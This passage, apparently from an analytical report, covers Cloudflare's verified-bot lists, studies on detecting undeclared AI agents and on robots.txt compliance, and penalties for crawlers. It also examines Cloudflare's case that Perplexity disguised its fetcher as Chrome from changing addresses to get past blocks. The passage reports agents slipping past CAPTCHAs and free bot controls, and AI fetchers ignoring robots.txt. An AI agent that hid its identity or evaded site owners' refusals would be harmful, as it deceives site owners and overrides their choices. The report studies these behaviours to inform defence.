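Cloudflare used to keep two lists, verified bots and signed agents. Verified bots were mostly crawlers that each worked for a single company. Lee's *The age of agents* announced the signed agents list in August 2025, for agents that take instructions from many users and run on a platform that signs their requests. The first entries were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser, Cloudflare's own remote browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

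According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026), the company merged its lists of bots on 1 July 2026. Every entry is now a verified bot with one of two labels. "Direct" means that only the operator can send requests as that bot, and "Intermediary" means that many end users can. The "Intermediary" label serves as a warning to website owners who trust a remote-browser company but may not trust all its customers.

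An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, giving the location of its key file or address list. To be approved, the bot must identify itself honestly, by signature, by a published address list with a stable name, or by reverse DNS. It must also behave acceptably, which includes obeying robots.txt, making requests at a reasonable rate and not evading website owners' preferences. Cloudflare adds approved bots to BotBase, its public database. If it refuses a bot, the operator can see the reason in the dashboard.

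Cloudflare has promised faster approval to applicants with well-formed signatures, which gives operators a reason to adopt its preferred method. Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, an older version of the rules, required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's traffic samples. A small operator's new crawler could have struggled to reach that number if sites blocked it for being unverified. The current policy page mentions no minimum.

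Cloudflare can also take verified status away, as it did with Perplexity in August 2025. Grounds for removal include sharing listed addresses with another service, leaving security flaws unfixed, and sending traffic that doesn't match the stated purpose. An AI crawler can also lose its status for ignoring "crawl-delay", a line in robots.txt that asks crawlers to wait between requests, even though that line is not part of the formal robots.txt standard. In the current version of *Verified bots*, Cloudflare also reserves the right to remove all of an organisation's bots if the organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another.

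The two tests require different kinds of trust in Cloudflare. Any competent engineer can repeat the signature check and get the same answer. But Cloudflare judges whether a bot has behaved acceptably using traffic records that outsiders mostly can't see.

### The objection to one company's list

Critics argue that Cloudflare's list replaces an open web with one in which developers need a company's permission. The programmer Jordi Montes compared the list to a border checkpoint and asked, "An allowlist run by ONE company?" *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, an article in the newsletter The Torment Nexus, quotes Montes and discloses that he has built a payment service for AI agents. It adds that Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, raised similar concerns.

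Some of the critics sell scraping services. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many*, by its chief executive, Or Lenchner, accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth for public information and advertises Bright Data's own tool for reading websites without being blocked. Crawlbase, which also sells scraping, points out that Cloudflare added signatures to its verified-bot programme on 1 July 2025, the day it began blocking AI crawlers by default. Crawlbase's point is fair, since the new default made Cloudflare's approval more valuable. But both firms would lose business if websites could reliably refuse crawlers that don't identify themselves. Lenchner advises publishers to put anything private behind a login, which would leave a newspaper no way to stay open to human readers while refusing machines.

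Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls signatures the right foundation but objects to Cloudflare's role. Nemethi argues that Cloudflare sets the policy, runs the approval process and sells the resulting service, so new or unusual agents start at a disadvantage wherever its list is the accepted mark of trust. Nemethi asks for neutral directories that don't depend on any single company.

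The engineers in Montreal worried about signatures themselves, regardless of who keeps the list. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that checks what price a shop shows to an anonymous visitor, run by Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it a different price. Gillmor also feared that scrapers and websites would continue their contest, and that signatures would mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Mark Nottingham warned that traffic could become concentrated in a few established bots, because reputation builds up over time. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good substitute for evidence about behaviour.

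The group's founding documents reflect the same worry, though less strongly in the final version. An earlier *DRAFT Charter* called for a design that would not introduce any new "choke points" around bot identity. Under the approved charter, the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

Much of this objection is sound, but it is weaker when a newspaper has itself decided to refuse unidentified visitors than when a site's owner has made no decision and access depends on Cloudflare's approval. Cloudflare has traditionally exempted verified bots from its default bot settings, so a crawler whose application is rejected can lose that exemption on a great many websites at once. The Consumer Reports case is harder because the shop's owner has made a decision, and the public may be worse off for it. An anonymous method like Rescorla and Barnes's might solve that problem, but a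 neutral list would not.

### Registries that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a common format for registries of bots and agents. The company's reply to the charge of gatekeeping is that "anyone can maintain and host these lists."

A registry in this format is a text file with one address per line, each leading to an operator's keys. A library association could publish a registry of archive crawlers, for example, and a newspaper could import it and admit every crawler on it. The newspaper's server or CDN would still fetch the keys from each operator's own website, so the association could not forge a crawler's signature.

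*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) sets out the format in more detail. An entry can lead to a "card" with the bot's name, a contact address, its purpose, how often it expects to make requests and the name site owners can use for it in robots.txt. That last field would be useful because a signature identifies an address, while many site owners write their rules for names like GPTBot. However, most fields are optional, and operators fill in the cards themselves, so a stated purpose such as "search" is only the operator's claim.

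If the format were widely adopted, an operator could publish its details once instead of applying separately to every company that keeps a list. Website owners could choose or combine lists, and keep their choice if they moved to another CDN. John Levine, another participant in Montreal, compared the situation to email, where systems for judging senders are still imperfect after three decades of development.

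So far, the evidence only partly supports Cloudflare's reply. Cloudflare publishes its own list in the open format and has released demonstration code that lets a website running the Caddy web server import several registries. A site owner with some technical skill can therefore check signatures and choose whom to trust without being a Cloudflare customer. Edge and Fingerprint also offer checking services, so Cloudflare has no monopoly on checking.

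Publishing a registry is much easier than getting Cloudflare to act on it. In October 2025 the company said it was still working on support for registries in its bot controls. Its current policy page still lists only one way to get verified status, which is to apply to Cloudflare. The registry format is also less settled than Web Bot Auth. The June 2026 version is an individual draft by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon, and some of its fields are still marked as unfinished. It also allows registry owners to keep their lists private.

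Anyone can publish a list, but on Cloudflare's network only Cloudflare's own list determines verified status. The company's reply would be far more convincing if customers could select the library association's registry in the bot settings and have it count as much as Cloudflare's approval.

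## Detecting AI systems that do not identify themselves

If a crawler or agent gives no name, or a false one, a CDN has to identify it from how it connects and behaves. The CDN may mistakenly admit an agent that the website's owner wants to block, or block a person the owner wants to reach. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly in small experiments. They have also measured how often AI systems break the rules, which affects how much detection a website needs.

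### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

In their robots.txt test, Liu and colleagues used two small websites. On one, they used an asterisk to refuse every crawler, and on the other, they refused AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own web pages and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt. The seven were GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's crawler, OpenAI's search crawler, and crawlers from Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider read the file but fetched pages anyway, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

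In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open pages on the two sites. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and obeyed it. Many third-party apps in ChatGPT's store use their developer's own crawler instead. The researchers asked each of 5,000 popular apps to fetch a page and traced the requests to 23 crawlers. Twenty never fetched robots.txt, one read and obeyed it, one usually didn't read it, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

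A newspaper that disallows ChatGPT's crawler in its robots.txt file could still find its articles in a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI obeys the file, but the user may have opened an app from OpenAI's store whose developer ignores it.

The two test sites held only basic text and images, few crawlers came, and the results may be out of date. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) had more traffic in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, which followed 130 bots that declared who they were across 36 websites at their university for 40 days. On one site, they tightened robots.txt in steps. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.618 when they asked bots only to wait between requests and 0.261 when they asked bots to stay away completely.

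These results look worse than those of Liu and colleagues mainly because the two studies cover different bots, so both could be right. Liu and colleagues counted nine AI crawlers, mostly from large companies, while Kim and colleagues included many kinds of bot from many operators. The university study covers only one institution and accepts the names bots give, so it would attribute an impostor's behaviour to the company the impostor imitated.

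### TollBit's figures and the dispute over user requests

TollBit regularly publishes figures on AI traffic to its customers' websites. It sells bot monitoring and content licences, so reports of widespread disobedience are good for its business. Its customers may also have joined because they had a problem with AI crawlers.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) gives the first two figures in this table. Digiday reported the third and PPC Land (2026) the fourth.

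| Period | Share breaking robots.txt | What TollBit counted |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests from AI bots |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | Requests from AI bots |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | Requests from AI bots |
| January to June 2026 | About 15% | Identified AI page fetchers, on European sites |

The drop to 15% is not evidence that AI companies have become more obedient. The latest figure covers only sites in Europe and only page fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, which open a page when someone asks an assistant a question. It leaves out training and search crawlers. It also seems to be a share of fetchers, whereas the earlier figures are shares of requests.

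ChatGPT-User accounts for much of the problem. It ignored robots.txt up to 42% of the time in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. In the first half of 2026, it accessed off-limits pages on nearly half of the European sites that barred it by name. Bytespider and Youbot did the same on a similar share of the sites that barred them.

OpenAI disputes that this is disobedience, arguing that robots.txt rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page (Search Engine Journal, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). But its documentation contained language about compliance for ChatGPT-User until 9 December 2025, which was most of the quarter with the 42% figure. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says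 that all three of its bots obey the file.

If a reader asks ChatGPT to summarise an article that a newspaper has closed to ChatGPT-User, TollBit counts the fetch as a breach, because it counts every request for a closed page regardless of the operator's policy. OpenAI treats the fetch as something like the reader's own visit. TollBit's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how often fetches go against site owners' wishes, but a poor guide to how often AI companies break their own promises.

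Lesser-known bots also look better in these figures because fewer sites have rules against them. Only 9% of the European sites refuse Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land warns that a low count may reflect obscurity rather than good behaviour.

A more serious gap is that TollBit can attribute a request to an AI company only if something in the request identifies the company. TollBit says that agents in AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet show up in a website's logs as ordinary Chrome users. If such an agent opens a closed page, TollBit probably counts the visit as human. To find out whether a company fetches pages without identifying itself, an investigator has to set up a test, as Cloudflare did with Perplexity.

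### Recognising an agent from its traces

A visitor that does not identify itself still leaves technical traces. Its requests come from a network address. When it opens an encrypted connection, its software sends a first message whose format varies between programs. A script on the page can also read details of the browser and the computer, such as the screen size and the installed fonts. Detection companies call a combination of such details a fingerprint.

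Fayolle and colleagues measured how much each trace reveals. In January and February 2026 they sent six AI agents and several older automation tools to a set of test websites, and also visited the sites by hand, which gave them 1,383 usable visits. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the fingerprints to identify the tool behind each visit, or to recognise that the visitor was a person, and tested it on the rest.

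| Traces used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| First message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser and computer details | 93.1% |
| All of them | 99.3% |

Agents running on a company's cloud servers were easier to recognise than those on a user's own computer. The researchers also tried existing defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got through all of them, even though the traces contained enough information to recognise these agents.

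The 99.3% figure probably overstates how well the method would work on the public. All the human visits came from two Linux computers belonging to the researchers, so the classifier only had to learn to recognize those two machines. A real website receives visits from thousands of combinations of device and browser.

The FP-Agent study, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, used a larger group of people and added evidence about visitors' behavior. The researchers built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop, or reply in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, 1,000 times each. They also recruited 56 students, who produced 546 runs on their own computers. A script recorded the usual browser details and how each visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse.

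The researchers scored their classifier with F1, a single score that reflects both how many of the visits it assigns to a group belong there and how many of the group's visits it finds. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, 0.9994 using behaviour alone, and 1 using both.

Browser details did worse here partly because three of the agents sometimes left identical traces when they ran on the same computer. The classifier confused those agents with each other more than with people. This confusion would matter little to a newspaper that wants to refuse every agent, but it would matter a good deal to one that has licensed its articles to a single AI company. The students' computers also differed from the ones the agents ran on, so an agent in a user's own browser could be much harder to tell from its user.

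Behaviour takes time to observe. The combined classifier came close to its best performance after about a minute, while a classifier using only behaviour needed about three minutes. An agent buying a ticket may well spend that long on the site, so the seller could act before the payment. A crawler that downloads an article and leaves does no typing or scrolling, so there is no such behaviour to classify.

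The near-perfect scores also depended on testing the classifier on tasks it had seen in training. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser details added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Real websites probably differ from each other more than these three tasks did, and the classifier had no category for an agent it had never seen. Some operators also try to evade detection, so detectors may need frequent retraining.

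### What Cloudflare's free tools missed

Wang and colleagues put the same website behind Cloudflare and turned on two free controls, one for blocking particular AI bots and one for blocking all AI crawlers. They then had the seven agents repeat the three tasks. FP-Agent had recognised all seven, but Cloudflare stopped only Meta's Manus, and the other six finished the tasks.

The comparison favored FP-Agent. The researchers had trained it on the same seven agents and the same website, and it could observe a whole session before classifying it, whereas a CDN often has to decide at the first request. Cloudflare's free controls were mainly meant to block crawlers it already knew, and the test did not cover its paid detection service. The paper also came out before Cloudflare introduced its separate Agent control in July 2026.

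Failing to block an agent also does not prove that Cloudflare failed to recognise it. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests and has been on Cloudflare's list since 2025, so Cloudflare may have recognised it without applying a rule against it. The results for the other agents are more worrying, because Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers but did not stop Claude and Comet, which were running on the researchers' own computers.

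Cloudflare's directory listed Manus as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably caught it because it had identified itself. If so, the free controls caught none of the seven by detection. An earlier test by Liu and colleagues also suggests that these controls relied heavily on names. They put their own site behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under the names of AI crawlers and 590 other programs. Cloudflare's Block AI Bots switch stopped requests under 17 AI names. Cloudflare did not publish the list at the time, so an owner who turned on the switch could not know which crawlers it missed.

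Controls like these are useful to site owners against large companies' crawlers, which mostly give their real names, but much less useful against agents that look like ordinary browsers. They also discourage agents from identifying themselves. Manus lost access after it did so, while agents that had not identified themselves kept theirs.

### False alarms when most visitors are people

A CDN could block more hidden agents by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also block more people. People usually far outnumber agents, so even a small error rate can affect many people.

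Suppose a shop receives 100,000 visits in a week and 5% of them come from agents. Its CDN uses a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people.

1. There are 5,000 visits from agents and 95,000 from people.
2. The detector catches 95% of the 5,000 agents, which is 4,750.
3. It wrongly flags 2% of the 95,000 people, which is 1,900.
4. The CDN blocks 6,650 visitors in total, and 1,900 of them, or 29%, are people.

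The shop's owner might hear that the detector is "95% accurate" and assume that 95% of blocked visitors are agents. The true figure is 71%. The general formula for the share of blocked visitors who are people is:

```
f(1 - a) / (f(1 - a) + ca)
```

Here `a` is the share of visits that come from agents, `c` is the share of agents the detector catches, and `f` is the share of people it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on `a`, which has nothing to do with the quality of the detector:

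| Visits from agents | Agents blocked | People blocked | People among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 68% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 1,900 | 29% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,600 | 8% |

Nobody has a reliable figure for `a`. TollBit's data for late 2025, reported by Digiday, show one visit from an AI bot for every 31 from people, or about 3%. That includes crawlers as well as agents, but misses agents that pass for people. The share is rising. According to Fortune (2026), HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. As agents become more common, a smaller proportion of blocked visitors will be people. But the number of people blocked hardly changes, as the table shows, so a vendor could report steady progress while blocking about as many of a shop's customers as before.

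The owner can also choose a more cautious detector, such as one that catches only 80% of agents but wrongly flags just 0.2% of people. If agents made 5% of 100,000 visits, the CDN would block 4,000 agents and 190 people. A concert promoter fighting automated ticket buyers might still prefer the stricter detector. A public health service would probably prefer the cautious one, since a missed agent does it little harm and a blocked patient may need the information. A false alarm also does less harm if the person can get it corrected quickly.

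FP-Agent's perfect score does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%. The researchers kept a fifth of the runs for testing, probably including about 109 by humans. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of people would have about an 11% chance of making no mistakes in 109 independent runs. The students who produced the human runs repeated the tasks, so those runs were not independent, and the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests. Showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one person in a thousand would require testing thousands of people.

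All 56 participants were undergraduates, so further tests would need a wider range of people. Someone who uses voice control, or lets a password manager fill in forms, may produce typing and mouse movements unlike those of most students. If a detector makes more mistakes with such people, an average false-alarm rate will not show it. A CDN that sells detection should publish its false-alarm rate separately for people who use assistive technology.

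### Researchers' crawlers among the blocked

False alarms also affect automated visitors with harmless purposes. Gundelach and colleagues, at the University of Bamberg, tested the 10,000 most popular sites from a data centre in Nuremberg between 27 February and 2 March 2026. They used four set-ups, running the Chromium and Firefox browsers each with and without a visible window. They counted a site as blocking a set-up if it returned one of three error codes.

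| Company serving the site | Sites in the sample | Sites that blocked at least one set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 1,720 | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 321 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 5.1% |

Every visit in the study was automated, with no human visitors for comparison, so the 37% rate for Cloudflare's sites does not show how often they turn people away. About half of the blocked sites returned a Cloudflare challenge, which a person's browser might have passed. Visits from a home connection or another country could also have produced different results.

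Of the 10,000 sites, 15.2% blocked Chromium running without a window, while about 7% blocked each of the other three set-ups. Chromium's requests disclose when it is running without a window. The researchers found that this disclosure alone explained about three quarters of the extra blocks they re-examined, so here too websites were mostly detecting visitors that identified themselves.

The researchers attributed the behaviour of 82% of the blocking sites to bot detection, either because the page carried a known company's marks or because the site blocked some set-ups and admitted others. The other 18% blocked every set-up that got a response, perhaps for reasons unrelated to bots, such as a rule against foreign visitors or a badly configured server. Blocking could become more common, because 46% of the sites that loaded properly checked for signs found only in automated browsers, far more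 than the share that blocked any set-up.

Some owners will have meant to refuse every automated visitor, but many on Cloudflare's free plans may simply have kept the default.

For research, the main danger is a biased sample, because blocked sites cluster on particular CDNs. If a researcher dropped every site in this sample that blocked at least one set-up, Cloudflare's share of the sample would fall from 21% to 16%. Starting with more sites would not help, because the same kinds of site would go missing. If site owners who use Cloudflare differ from others, for example in how they track visitors, the study's results would be wrong for the web as a whole. The results would be even less accurate if the study's software mistook a challenge page for a site's real content.

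Gundelach and colleagues read 81 studies published between 2020 and 2025 that used automated browsers, and found that 83% did not discuss blocking and only 5% gave a figure for it. Even a careful researcher might miss blocking on Akamai's network, because 103 of the 110 sites there that blocked the Bamberg team returned a plain error page that did not show whether bot detection was the cause.

Sites that refuse all automated browsers also make it harder to measure how many sites block AI crawlers. When Liu and colleagues tested which of the 10,000 most popular sites block Anthropic's crawlers, 15% refused their automated browser whatever name it gave. The researchers had to leave those sites out, so their estimate that 14% of popular sites block the crawlers is a minimum.

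Gundelach and colleagues recommend that researchers state which browser and settings they used, how many sites blocked them, which companies served the sites in the sample, and whether they tried to avoid detection. This would let readers judge the likely bias, though it would not recover the missing pages. Verified status from Cloudflare might get a research crawler into more sites, but it would not help a study of blocking itself, because a verified crawler can't measure how Cloudflare treats other visitors.

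## Choosing a penalty and checking whether it works

When a visitor seems to be breaking a rule, the CDN or the website's owner has to choose a response. Some responses delay one visitor by a few seconds, and others can cut an AI company off from many websites. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Penalty | Cost to the AI company | Cost to the website | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
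| Challenge, such as a CAPTCHA | An extra step, which some agents can pass | Some visitors give up | A few seconds, or the whole visit for people who can't solve it |
| Refusal | Loses the page | May lose readers who would have found it through AI answers | Vaguer answers, or a task the agent can't finish |
| Decoy pages | Wastes computing and collects useless text | May mislead a real visitor | Irrelevant answers |
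| Demand for payment | Pays for the page or loses it | As for a refusal, if nobody pays | Fewer sources if the company won't pay |
| Delisting | Loses its exemption from default bot settings | May lose a crawler the owner wanted | Fewer sources across many sites |
| Block across the CDN's network | Loses pages on every site that uses the rule, even under a false name | Depends on the CDN's detection | As for delisting, and some people may be blocked by mistake |
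| Lawsuit | Legal costs, and perhaps damages or a court order | Legal costs and a long wait | May lose a product altogether |

The right penalty depends partly on how sure the CDN is that a flagged visitor is not a person. In the earlier shop example, 1,900 of the 6,650 visitors that the detector flagged were people. A challenge would delay most of those people by a few seconds, while a refusal would lose the shop up to 1,900 customers.

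Decoy pages are riskier still, because a person who receives one may not realise that anything is wrong. Cloudflare's version, AI Labyrinth, reduces this risk by hiding the links to the decoys from human visitors. A crawler that follows the links reaches AI-written pages unrelated to the site.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose that platforms restrict users' AI agents only to address concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. The rule is sensible for a CDN that sets defaults for other people's websites. It is less convincing for a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training data, since a newspaper doesn't normally have to prove harm before blocking a crawler.

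### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare delisted the AI search company Perplexity and began blocking traffic that it believed Perplexity had disguised. Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out Cloudflare's evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

The investigation began with complaints from customers. They had refused Perplexity in robots.txt and had also blocked its two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, in Cloudflare's firewall. The firewall was stopping both crawlers, but the customers found that Perplexity could still get at their content. Cloudflare's staff then ran a test:

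1. They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover.
2. They refused all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers in the firewall.
3. They asked Perplexity about the sites, and its answers included details of what was on them.
4. They examined the requests. After a block on the declared crawler, more requests arrived from software that claimed to be Chrome on a Mac. These came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses kept changing.

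The staff repeated the test with ChatGPT. Its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped. When they removed the disallow rule from robots.txt and showed ChatGPT a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other crawler visited afterwards.

Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity-User made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised crawler another 3 to 6 million, across tens of thousands of domains. If those estimates are right, Perplexity disguised between a tenth and a quarter of this traffic.

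Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots. It also added the disguised crawler's fingerprint to the rule that customers, including those on free plans, can use to block AI crawlers. The block was therefore available across the network but took effect only on sites whose owners used that rule. Where the block worked, Perplexity answered from other sources and gave less detail.

A milder penalty might have been enough on many sites. Corral and colleagues report that the disguised crawler could not pass Cloudflare's challenges, so a site owner could have used a challenge to stop it and still let human visitors through.

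### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity rejected the accusation in a blog post. It argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling, because the software is acting as that person's assistant and not building a store of pages. It also argued that Cloudflare had attributed other people's traffic to it. According to Perplexity, the 3 to 6 million requests came from Browserbase, the remote-browser company, whose service Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

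The first argument is reasonable when applied to robots.txt, and OpenAI has since taken a similar position on ChatGPT-User, but it doesn't justify the disguise. The customers who complained had blocked Perplexity-User by name. Perplexity uses that fetcher for its users' questions, so these customers had refused the kind of visit that Perplexity was defending.

The second argument casts more doubt on the traffic estimate than on the test. Hardly anyone else could have known about the test sites, so it is fair to connect the disguised requests with Perplexity's answers, even if a contractor's browser sent them. The estimate for the whole network depends on a fingerprint that Cloudflare described only as a combination of machine learning and network signals. If Browserbase's other customers had the same fingerprint, Cloudflare could have counted their requests as Perplexity's. The evidence for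 delisting Perplexity was fairly good, but the 3 to 6 million figure is much less certain.

### What happened afterwards

Corral and colleagues expected the disguised crawler's behaviour to change as soon as they published, so their findings may describe only the summer of 2025. Delisting also does little to an agent that never identified itself, such as the one in Perplexity's Comet browser, which got past Cloudflare's free controls in the test by Wang and colleagues.

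Amazon then sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) notes that The New York Times sued Perplexity the next month, accusing it of scraping and reproducing articles despite repeated demands to stop.

Cloudflare had held up ChatGPT as the good example, but within months ChatGPT-User was often ignoring robots.txt, according to TollBit's figures.

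It is hard to show that penalties have made AI companies change their crawlers. Some developments look promising. OpenAI's agent signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, several large companies have promised to honour a shared opt-out from training, and Cloudflare has put pressure on Google over its mixed-use crawler. But these companies also faced lawsuits, licence negotiations and possible regulation. Other developments were setbacks. OpenAI removed its language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt, and according to Cloudflare, Perplexity responded to blocks by hiding its crawler's identity.

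Cloudflare could produce better evidence by repeating its test. If it set up new unlisted sites every few months and published each AI company's results, outsiders could see whether a company's conduct improved after a penalty.

### What blocking does to news sites

Website owners also need to know what they might lose by blocking AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied news sites that refused these crawlers in robots.txt, mostly in the second half of 2023. The main sample was 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually blocked.

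The study compared the change in visits at sites that had blocked with the change at sites that blocked later or never. If visits fell by 9% at the first group and 2% at the second over the same weeks, the estimated effect of blocking would be a drop of about 7%. This method assumes that, without blocking, visits to both groups would have followed the same trend.

They used three sources of traffic data, with these results for the first six weeks after a block:

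| Source of traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, estimates of total visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimates that aim to leave out bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, browsing records of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero. But the three estimates are close together, and the Comscore figure covers only people, so missing bots probably don't explain the fall.

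Zhao and Berman also checked for other explanations. Falling traffic did not predict which sites would block. When they gave sites made-up blocking dates, the apparent effect was close to zero. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 had changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time.

They suggest that chatbots mentioned blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting those papers' sites. The speed of the fall makes this explanation a little doubtful. GPTBot collects training data, and a model trained without a newspaper's latest articles would normally reach the public months later, not within six weeks. Blocks on crawlers that fetch pages for live answers could have an effect sooner, but few people reached news sites through chatbots in 2023.

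The loss may also be temporary, and small sites may escape it. After about 20 weeks, Zhao and Berman could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. For news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, they estimated a rise of 1.7%, but the interval, from −9.3% to +13.9%, is too wide to rule out either a real loss or a real gain.

The study ends in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries in search results. Far more people use AI to find information now, so being absent from AI answers could hurt a newspaper more than it did then. The study also concerns robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. A CDN's block would keep out those crawlers too, which could increase both the protection and the loss.

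A large publisher should watch for a 7% loss after blocking, since that is a real possibility. Some publishers in the study removed their blocks in 2024. A small publisher has no good evidence that it will lose readers by blocking.

### Charging for each page

An owner who is willing to sell pages but not give them away can ask for payment. The web's technical standards reserve an error code for this, "402 Payment Required", but websites hardly used it for decades.

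Cloudflare uses the 402 code in two ways. In the first, customers on paid plans can send a blocked crawler a 402 response with their own message, such as a contact address for licensing. This option has been available since August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2025). The response carries no price, and the crawler can't pay on the spot. A plain 403 would block access to the page just as well, but a 402 also signals to the crawler's operator that the owner might sell access.

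The other use is pay per crawl, which Cloudflare opened to selected customers on 1 July 2025. The owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers to charge. A purchase then works like this:

1. The crawler requests an article.
2. Cloudflare checks who sent the request, so that it can bill the right company, and replies with a 402 and the price.
3. The crawler's software compares the price with its operator's limit. If the price is too high, it leaves without the page.
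4. Otherwise it repeats the request with a line accepting the price.
5. Cloudflare sends the article, confirms the charge and later passes the money to the owner.

A simplified reply in step 2 looks like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

A crawler can also save a step by including the maximum price it will pay in its first request. It pays only for pages it receives.

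### Whether AI companies pay

AI companies pay for content, though the clearest evidence is from negotiated licences. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Even Perplexity licensed articles from Gannett, which owns USA Today and more than 200 local newspapers, a few days before Cloudflare delisted Perplexity.

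The evidence for payment by the page is much weaker. Cloudflare's *Manage AI crawlers* still described pay per crawl as a closed beta test on 28 July 2026, more than a year after it began. Cloudflare would probably have opened the scheme to everyone by then if demand had been strong, although a successful test can also run for a long time.

A small site also has little bargaining power. News Corp can offer an AI company decades of archives from several famous newspapers, but a company asked to pay for a local newspaper's report can often find the same facts elsewhere. Pay per crawl spares small sites the cost of negotiating, but it doesn't give AI companies more reason to buy their pages.

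### One newspaper's sums

Suppose a local newspaper receives 1,000,000 visits a month and earns 2 cents from each, or $20,000. AI crawlers also fetch 100,000 of its pages a month without paying. If the newspaper charged them 1 cent a page and they paid for every page, it would earn another $1,000 a month.

A crawler that won't pay doesn't get the page, so for that crawler the charge works as a block. The newspaper may then lose readers who would have come across it through AI answers. The monthly gain or loss is:

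```
1,000 × s − 20,000 × L × (1 − s)
```

Here `s` is the share of fetches that crawlers pay for, and `L` is the share of visits the newspaper would lose if no crawler paid. The formula assumes the loss shrinks in proportion as more crawlers pay.

| Visits lost if no crawler pays | Result if nobody pays | Result if 10% of fetches are paid | Result if 50% are paid | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
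| 0% | $0 | +$100 | +$500 | 0% |
| 1% | −$200 | −$80 | +$400 | 17% |
| 7% | −$1,400 | −$1,160 | −$200 | 58% |

Except for the 7%, these figures are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on how many readers the newspaper loses. If it loses none, charging can't leave it worse off. With the loss that Zhao and Berman estimated for large publishers, crawlers would have to pay for well over half of their fetches before the newspaper made a net gain.

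A local newspaper is probably nearer the top row. It can lower the risk further by charging only training crawlers and letting in those that fetch pages for search or to answer users' questions. Even if every crawler paid, though, the $1,000 would be only 5% of what the newspaper earns from its readers. A higher price would earn more per sale but probably drive more crawlers away.

These calculations leave out the cost of serving crawlers. A site with high traffic costs could save money by charging crawlers even if none of them paid.

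### When US courts back a block

A website's owner can normally refuse a crawler without a court's permission. If an AI company gets around the refusal, the owner may have to go to court to stop it or claim damages. The owner, rather than the CDN, usually has to sue, because the CDN often has no contract with the crawler's operator and doesn't own the content.

US law offers several grounds, and each covers only some cases.

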